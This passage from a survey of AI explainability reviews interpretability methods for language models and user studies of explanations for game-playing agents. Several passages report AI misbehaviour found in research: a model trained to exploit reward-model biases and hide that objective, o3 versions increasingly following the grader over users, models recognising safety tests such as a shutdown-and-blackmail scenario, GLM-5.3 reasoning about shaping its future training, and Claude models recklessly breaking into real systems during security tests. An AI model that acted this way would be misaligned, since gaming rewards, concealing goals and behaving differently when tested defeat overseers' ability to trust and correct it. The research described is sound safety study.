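A thousand attribution graphs would be like a thousand local explanations of the loan model, with the added difficulty that attention is frozen in each graph, so which earlier tokens the model drew on is fixed in advance. The graph for Dallas shows what information moved but not why the model drew it from those tokens, and the attention would be different on another prompt. A feature that was never active on the first thousand prompts could also be decisive on the next one.

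The network's weights, its fixed internal numbers, are the same for every prompt, so they may be a better basis for a global explanation, but they are hard to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain why in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. A model represents more features than it has separate dimensions for, so unrelated features can end up strongly connected. Some of these *interference weights* have no useful effect, and others make the model slightly worse. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found many connections that went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. These connections would look like part of the mechanism to someone reading the weights. They would never appear in the graphs, but their absence wouldn't rule out that they matter elsewhere.

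Turner and colleagues study the problem in a model with a single layer, which is much simpler than current models. In this model, they can score each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps.

Explaining a group of similar prompts is more practical. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When a sentence before the question implied that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers found that harm-detection features interacted with refusal features, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

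This is a group explanation of a mechanism, and the intervention supports it across the whole set. The 48.1% score also bears on purpose, because it is about what guessing would produce, while a model that consistently hid the correct answer would have scored close to 0%. The mechanism doesn't seem to require any plan to mislead the user.

### Translating activations into text

Graphs take a lot of effort to read, so researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in words. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, using examples that pair activations with questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that researchers can only prepare such examples if they already have some way of knowing what the activations contain.

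Their alternative, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), needs no correct answers. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* $V$ receives one activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* $R$ receives only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training reduces the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2, \qquad \text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

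Always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The researchers first trained both copies on short summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

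False statements are a bigger problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. All of these checks apply to statements about the text the model had read. An auditor is usually more interested in statements about the model's reasons, which can't be checked against a text.

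*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a related objection in its title. A description can identify an activation without explaining what the model does with it. A description that merely sounds sensible is also weak evidence. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several established methods, including feature attribution, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

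Interventions partly achieve this. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", the descriptions at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, though the method worked only about half the time. Adding anything about mice could make the word "mouse" more likely, but this objection is weaker for the test with odd and even numbers. In that test, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", which mentions neither kind of number, and the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same sort.

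NLAs seem most useful for suggesting explanations that other methods can check. In one audit, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because features for a number ending in 91 outweighed those for 92. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. If they had read only the description at the answer token, they might have concluded the opposite.

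Other methods differ in what they translate. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a feature without reference to any prompt, so its descriptions are meant to hold for the whole model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses a single decoder for activations from several models, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) adds a training stage meant to reduce invented content. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve a simpler tool that lists the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The original tool averaged over many token positions, some very noisy. The new one sorts the activations into clusters, fits each separately and mostly discards those that give poor results.

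### Following a whole run

A language-model agent can work on a task for hours, so describing one activation explains little of what it did. The simplest way to cover a whole run is to sample activations from it. To find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript, translated their activations into descriptions and had a second model grade them. They counted a run as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

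In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer called Kyle would shut it down and that he was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Its good behaviour might therefore reflect how it usually acts, or only how it acts when a situation looks like a test.

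Because the rule flags a run if any of its 50 sampled descriptions is flagged, it is sensitive to small error rates. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of descriptions, independently, it would flag about 5% of runs by mistake, and at an error rate of 1% it would flag 39%. On ordinary coding work, it flagged 2 runs out of 50, and both were conversations about designing tests, so errors were probably rare. The measure also fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as it should. However, it doesn't show when in a run the suspicion arose or whether it changed any decision.

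Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Across five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In one transcript, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The explanation thus extended from one strange answer to a pattern across several transcripts, and then to its cause in training. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, look for features averaged over a whole turn of a conversation, which may be a more natural unit than the token for this kind of work.

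People still assemble the explanations for long runs with serious consequences. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, and found no attempt to hide this. This conclusion explains several runs by a common tendency, much as a policy-level explanation does. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

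These methods can detect a theme, and sometimes when it appears, but an investigator has to work out which step led to the next. None of them produces anything like a BDI agent's tree of goals and plans.

### Looking for lasting goals

A goal-level explanation of a model's failures assumes that the failures serve some goal, which isn't certain. A January 2026 paper listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* is about whether failing AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended or will be a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal.

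Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting a goal in a model and asking others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The goal they planted was to get high scores from *reward models*, which rate answers during training in place of human judges. They first trained a language model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to avoid revealing its objective when asked.

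The model also exploited the five biases it had only read about. This is the most important result for a goal-level explanation, because the hidden goal predicted it and a list of 47 habits would not have.

Four teams who knew nothing about the goal then had three days to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal. They used a mix of sparse autoencoders (which split activations into features, much as transcoders do), attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the goal.

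The result shows that a hidden goal can be found, but the conditions were favourable. The training data included documents describing the biases, and there might be no such documents for a goal that arose by accident. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents investigate the same model. Agents with an NLA did better than agents with other tools and could succeed without access to the training data, though the goal was still planted.

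Goals that arise in ordinary training are harder to establish, because several of them usually fit the same behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to distinguish two such goals, pleasing users and pleasing the grader, which lead to the same behaviour whenever users and grader want the same thing. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

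The design is strong, much like the heater test for the rescue robot. It establishes that a tendency grew during this run, but not that reward is the model's only aim or that a version with safety training would behave the same way.

Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) relies on written reasoning instead. During training, GLM-5.3 occasionally wrote, unprompted, about how its present actions would affect future versions of the model. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. These statements deserve to be taken seriously, but counting them can't show how often the same consideration influenced the model without appearing in its written reasoning.

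Behavioural tests of a model's goals can also fail if the model recognises that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This increase shows that 0% was not a reliable estimate of how the model behaves in normal use. The 8% figure isn't reliable either, because the intervention only partly removed the effect of recognising tests.

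### Giving up on a full explanation, for now

For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks completely, by dividing them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include that developers need explanations of misbehaviour now, to catch it and find its causes, and that written reasoning may become a poorer guide as models do more of their work without writing it out. Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, although Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

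Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda and colleagues describe. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes that the original aim was too ambitious. The essay argues that the field misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe briefly. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could study the network itself without training transcoders to imitate it. Even with every neuron described, they would still have to explain how millions of readable parts combine over a long task and to identify the model's goals.

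### Does any system join the levels?

No existing system takes a user from one answer through the agent's plan and policy to its lasting goals. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes one in which an expert in a field such as medicine could ask about a model's behaviour, get an explanation in familiar terms and order a correction. The paper is a research agenda with eight open questions, and nobody has built the system.

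A case study in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* comes closest to connecting a single answer to a lasting goal. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same kind of planted goal as the model in the auditing game. One of the supposed biases of reward models was that they score poems higher when the last line is about the poem itself. Using the attribution graph for a single poem, the researchers traced such a line back to features representing the biases of reward models. Suppressing those features removed the line. The features were also active across conversations in general, including those unrelated to reward models.

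Here the explanations of one answer and of the lasting goal share a component, and intervening on that component changes the answer. This is much better than two explanations that merely agree. But the researchers already knew what the goal was, and one poem is a short task. For a goal that nobody planted, they would first have to find a candidate goal, then show that the same features influence decisions across many unrelated tasks and at many points in a long run.

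## Do people understand an AI better when they get more than one level?

A second explanation takes extra effort to understand, so it may not help the reader even when it is consistent with the first. Only a few experiments have compared or combined levels of explanation. Most used game-playing agents, because researchers can train an agent to have known priorities and then check whether people identify those priorities.

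### Adding heat maps to a strategy summary

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) reported what they believed was the first user study to combine the two levels for learned agents. Their global explanation was a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary, with five clips of an agent playing Pac-Man. Their local explanation was a *saliency map*, a green heat map laid over the video to show which parts of the image influenced an action.

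They divided 134 crowdworkers among four groups. Two groups saw clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and two saw clips from random moments, and one group in each pair also saw the heat maps. No group got local explanations alone, because someone has to choose which decisions to explain, and that choice already tells people something about the agent as a whole.

The participants studied three agents. One played for the ordinary score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. For each agent, participants described the strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. They then saw the agents in pairs and chose one from each pair to play on their behalf.

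| Clips | Heat maps | Chose the better agent | Score for picking the right objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

People who saw only random clips may have learned nothing about which agent was better, since guessing would pick the better agent half the time. Better clips clearly helped people pick the right objects. They also helped people choose between agents, though the difference was significant only when the clips had no heat maps.

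The heat maps did not significantly improve any of the results. With random clips, scores for picking objects were much lower with heat maps than without them. The researchers tested only for improvement, and their p-value of 0.965 implies that a test for harm would have given about 0.035. With this many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

People may have learned different things from the two levels. Those who saw heat maps more often noticed that the agents mostly used the area immediately around Pac-Man, while those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were better at identifying each agent's goal. Among people who saw the clips, the average score for written descriptions was 2.13 with heat maps and 1.50 without, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.088).

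### Why the heat maps helped so little

Many participants seem to have ignored the heat maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers mentioned the maps' green highlighting. The highlighting was hard to follow in a moving video, and people without a background in AI could misread it. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what to look at. The maps also looked similar whichever action they were supposed to explain.

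Researchers also have trouble with these maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims by altering the games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. A map of one agent was bright around such a gap, which suggested the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the bright area should have moved when the researchers moved the gap sideways. Instead, it faded or grew stronger depending on the gap's position, even when they moved the ball and paddle too.

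The other two claims concerned Amidar, the game whose agent had memorised its moves in the DARPA programme. The displayed score was often bright on the map. The agent played worse when the researchers changed the score on the screen, so it did depend on the score. But the brightness hardly changed, even though some alterations hurt the agent's play much more than others. Measurements showed no consistent relationship between enemies' brightness and their distance from the player, although enemies had seemed to get brighter as they approached, which would fit an agent that watches for danger. Moving the enemies closer also had almost no effect on their brightness.

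A saliency map shows which pixels affect an output, but it can't establish that the agent is aiming at the gap, which is a claim about purpose. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by intervening on the game.

Better maps may solve part of the problem. *Explain Your Move* (2019) introduces a method that highlights only what is relevant to the particular action, and reports that people found its maps of chess positions easier to interpret than earlier ones. This could help with maps that look the same for every action, but researchers would still need to test what people conclude from the new maps.

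### Adding expected rewards instead

Septon and colleagues kept the design with four groups but replaced the heat maps with reward decomposition. Bars under a still image of the game showed how much of each kind of reward the agent expected. The groups without bars watched short videos. After screening, the study with a driving game had 127 participants and the one with Pac-Man had 159.

The driving agents earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent cared about more, or that it was indifferent.

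The bars significantly improved people's answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS summaries helped only in Pac-Man, and adding them to the bars did not significantly improve answers overall in either game. The researchers think the combination may still help when an agent's priorities are close together. For example, one driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People identified this preference 55% of the time with both explanations, 44% with bars for ordinary moments, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with neither.

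The gap between 55% and 44% is small for groups of this size, and the confidence intervals overlap a lot. The researchers' second example, a Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pills, gives even weaker evidence. People with both explanations were right 31% of the time and people with HIGHLIGHTS alone 30%, but random guessing among three answers would give 33%.

Reward bars and heat maps both explain a single decision, but the bars probably worked better because they show the outcomes the agent expects from it, while people have to work out for themselves why a region on a heat map matters. The bars also come from the estimates the agent uses to choose its actions, and a still image is easier to study than a video.

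However, the researchers suggest that the bars may have been too well suited to the task. In Pac-Man, they had decided what each agent preferred partly from its reward estimates, which the bars displayed, so a participant could often get the answer by finding the tallest bar.

The bars may also have been inaccurate, because the agents used the hybrid reward architecture. The bars correctly divided up the totals that the agent compared, but they could misstate the rewards it would later collect.

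These two studies used different tasks, so they can't show exactly how much better reward bars are. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State University, compared both methods in one experiment. The agent controlled a tank and repeatedly chose which of four areas to attack. The 124 participants got saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. They tried to predict each of 14 decisions before seeing it explained, and at the end they described in writing how the agent worked.

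Only the group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither, according to the team's summary of its research, *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues). This suggests that people can learn something about a whole policy from a series of single decisions if they see both what the agent responds to and what it expects to gain. Both explanations were local, so the result isn't evidence for combining local explanations with global ones.

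### The illusion of understanding

People can also overestimate how much they have learned from single decisions. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues studied this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* with 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowdworkers, none of whom had a technical background. Participants saw SHAP explanations of individual predictions and had to work out from these how the model behaved in general. They became less confident in their understanding after the researchers examined it.

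Psychologists call this an *illusion of explanatory depth*. People feel they understand how a bicycle works, for instance, until somebody asks them to explain it in detail. A local explanation may encourage the same mistake because it is complete for the case it covers. A loan officer who has seen how Maria's score divides among her income, debt and late payments has no obvious reason to think anything is missing.

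A global explanation might correct this, but the evidence from predictive models is mixed. In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues examined a system that recommends research papers, first in an exploratory study with 30 people and then in a controlled study with another 30.

Having both explanations seemed to help people more than either alone when they had to explain how to improve the recommendations. But the global explanation alone seemed to work better than both together for quickly identifying papers the system had wrongly recommended or left out. This makes sense if the second explanation mainly gave people more to read. With so few participants, the results are suggestive at best. A bad paper recommendation also does little harm, and people might read the explanations more carefully if the decision were about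 a loan.

When people judge fairness, each level can reveal something that the other misses. In the 2019 study *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues had about 160 crowdworkers judge a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The study used four styles of explanation, two global and two local. Local explanations were better at exposing unfair treatment that affected only some cases, while global explanations tended to make people more confident in the model.

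That confidence can be misplaced. An accurate account of how a model works in general could reassure an auditor even though the model treats a particular defendant unfairly. An explanation of one defendant's score might also look reasonable even though the model is unfair to a whole group.

### Helping people find an agent's faults

After finding that none of its explanations was clearly best, the Oregon State team built a new agent to play a two-sided battle made with StarCraft II. The agent planned by predicting what would happen after each possible action, and the team showed people these predictions as a branching tree.

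In a study with 22 students, 11 saw the tree and 11 saw an explanation without the predicted future. The tree group made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the other group. Ten students in the tree group made at least one such statement, compared with five in the other group. The students evidently used the tree more, but these counts don't measure whether their conclusions were right.

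The researchers also noticed that people were spending effort on working out how to use the explanations. They therefore adapted the *after-action review*, a method of debriefing that the US Army developed in the 1970s. A facilitator first explains the setting and the agent's objective. For each decision, the person reviewing the agent then considers:

1. what should happen
2. what did happen
3. why it happened
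4. what they learned from it

At the end, they draw lessons from the decisions as a whole. The procedure leads people from single decisions to a view of the agent's policy, although the explanations stay the same. In earlier, mostly qualitative studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said the reviews helped them organise their thoughts. Some also used the tree to show that the agent's predictions were wrong.

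*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the review procedure helps people find faults. The 65 participants had experience of strategy games but no training in AI. All of them saw the same explanations of the agent's reasoning at two points in a game, and 33 followed the procedure. The explanations contained ten known faults. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would gain two units of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent's only building for making them could produce just one per round.

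| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a known fault | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant. People who simply report more problems usually also make more mistakes, so it is encouraging that the reports became more accurate too. The paper describes people using the review as almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of faults they found was about three times as large.

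Even with the review, participants missed more than three quarters of the faults, and most of their reports didn't match a known fault. Some of the unmatched reports may have been reasonable complaints, since the researchers had told them that anything they thought was a problem counted as one.

The study can't show how much each part of the procedure contributed to the improvement. The review group answered more questions about each decision, had to finish one part of the explanation before starting another, and could label the problems they found. They also spent significantly longer on the task, which may explain some of the improvement.

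Some people used the labels to group faults. One participant wrote "bad prediction", and another wrote "battlefield counting issues". People who used concept-based labels like these tended to find more faults, with correlations of about 0.5. Naming a pattern may have helped people find more examples of it, or those who were already good at the task may have been more likely to notice patterns.

Researchers can test this step from one failure to a pattern more directly by building an agent that fails under a known condition. *ASQ-IT* (2023) did this by combining two driving agents. One drove normally until a trigger occurred, such as the car being in the second lane below another car, and then the other took over. In one version, the second agent tried to hit other cars. Participants explored the combined agent's behaviour and tried to work out what was wrong with it. The task needed some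 knowledge of AI, so the study had only 13 participants.

People who use language-model agents face a similar problem when they check finished work. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared chat and workflow records of what an agent had done. It tested separately whether people understood the agent's steps and whether they correctly judged whether it had completed the task. In one task, the agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a real location in Europe. In another, it opened the existing reviews but then updated a spreadsheet without checking against them which reviews were old and should be left out.

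People checked the output, checked the workflow, or compared the two. Comparing them could reveal the mistake with the reviews, but might not reveal the one with the CV, because every step can look reasonable to someone who doesn't know that the place is fictional. A clear account of the steps is not enough to catch this kind of mistake, so people also need to check whether the agent's claims are true.

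### Results depend on the measure

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure but a poor guide to the others. When people analysed strategies in the study by Huber and colleagues, they were more satisfied with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and also did better with them. In the driving study by Septon and colleagues, reward bars improved people's answers but did not make them more satisfied or confident. In the BDI study, people trusted shorter explanations more than full ones but did not rate the shorter ones higher for quality.

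How well people predict an AI's behaviour depends heavily on which decisions they have to predict. In the tank game, reward bars helped more than saliency maps, but the share of correct predictions varied greatly from one decision to the next in every group. People showed no sign of improving over the 14 decisions. Studies that tested only a few of those decisions could have reached very different conclusions.

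Appropriate reliance means using an AI when it is likely to be right and overruling it when it isn't. Asking people which of two agents should play for them tests only part of this, because even the better agent can be wrong in some situations. Dodge and colleagues say they ultimately want people to know when to let an agent act for them. Their main experiments measured people's descriptions, their predictions and the faults they found, which are all useful for that decision but don't show whether people would make it well. The StarCraft study in the DARPA programme came closer to testing this, since participants could choose when to hand over their marines, but its explanations covered only one action at a time.

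### Mental load, small samples and simple tasks

Extra explanations can take more effort than they are worth, as the DARPA programme found. Khanna and colleagues report that the most effective explanations in their earlier research also came with a higher mental load. They expected the after-action review to increase mental load too, but found no significant difference on any of the five scales measuring it. However, about a fifth of the participants didn't complete the questionnaire, and the review group took longer.

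An AI could reduce the load by giving a short explanation first and adding detail only when someone asks. Kumar and Edan (2025), in *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, tried this with a robot arm that sorts cubes. When something went wrong, the robot first said only that an error had occurred. People could then ask what the error was and why it had happened. Eight of the ten participants fixed the problem when the answer to "why" was detailed, compared with five when it was brief. A difference of three people is too small to show that one version is better, and Kumar and Edan present the work as a feasibility study.

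Larger studies also have trouble detecting modest benefits. Huber and colleagues had about 33 people in each group, so a comparison between two groups would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Their results are good evidence against a large benefit from heat maps, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

Studies need even more people to test whether two levels together help more than the sum of their separate effects. A study with four groups needs about four times as many people for this as it does to detect a separate effect of the same size. None of the studies of agents had enough people to detect this extra benefit unless it was very large.

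The tasks are simple because researchers need to know the right answer to judge whether somebody has understood an agent. They can usually know it only if they chose the agent's rewards or planted its faults. Khanna and colleagues used faults that had arisen naturally, but had to exaggerate some of them because participants in pilot studies rarely noticed the originals. An operator supervising a real rescue robot would have to notice faults that had not been exaggerated, without knowing in advance that there were any.
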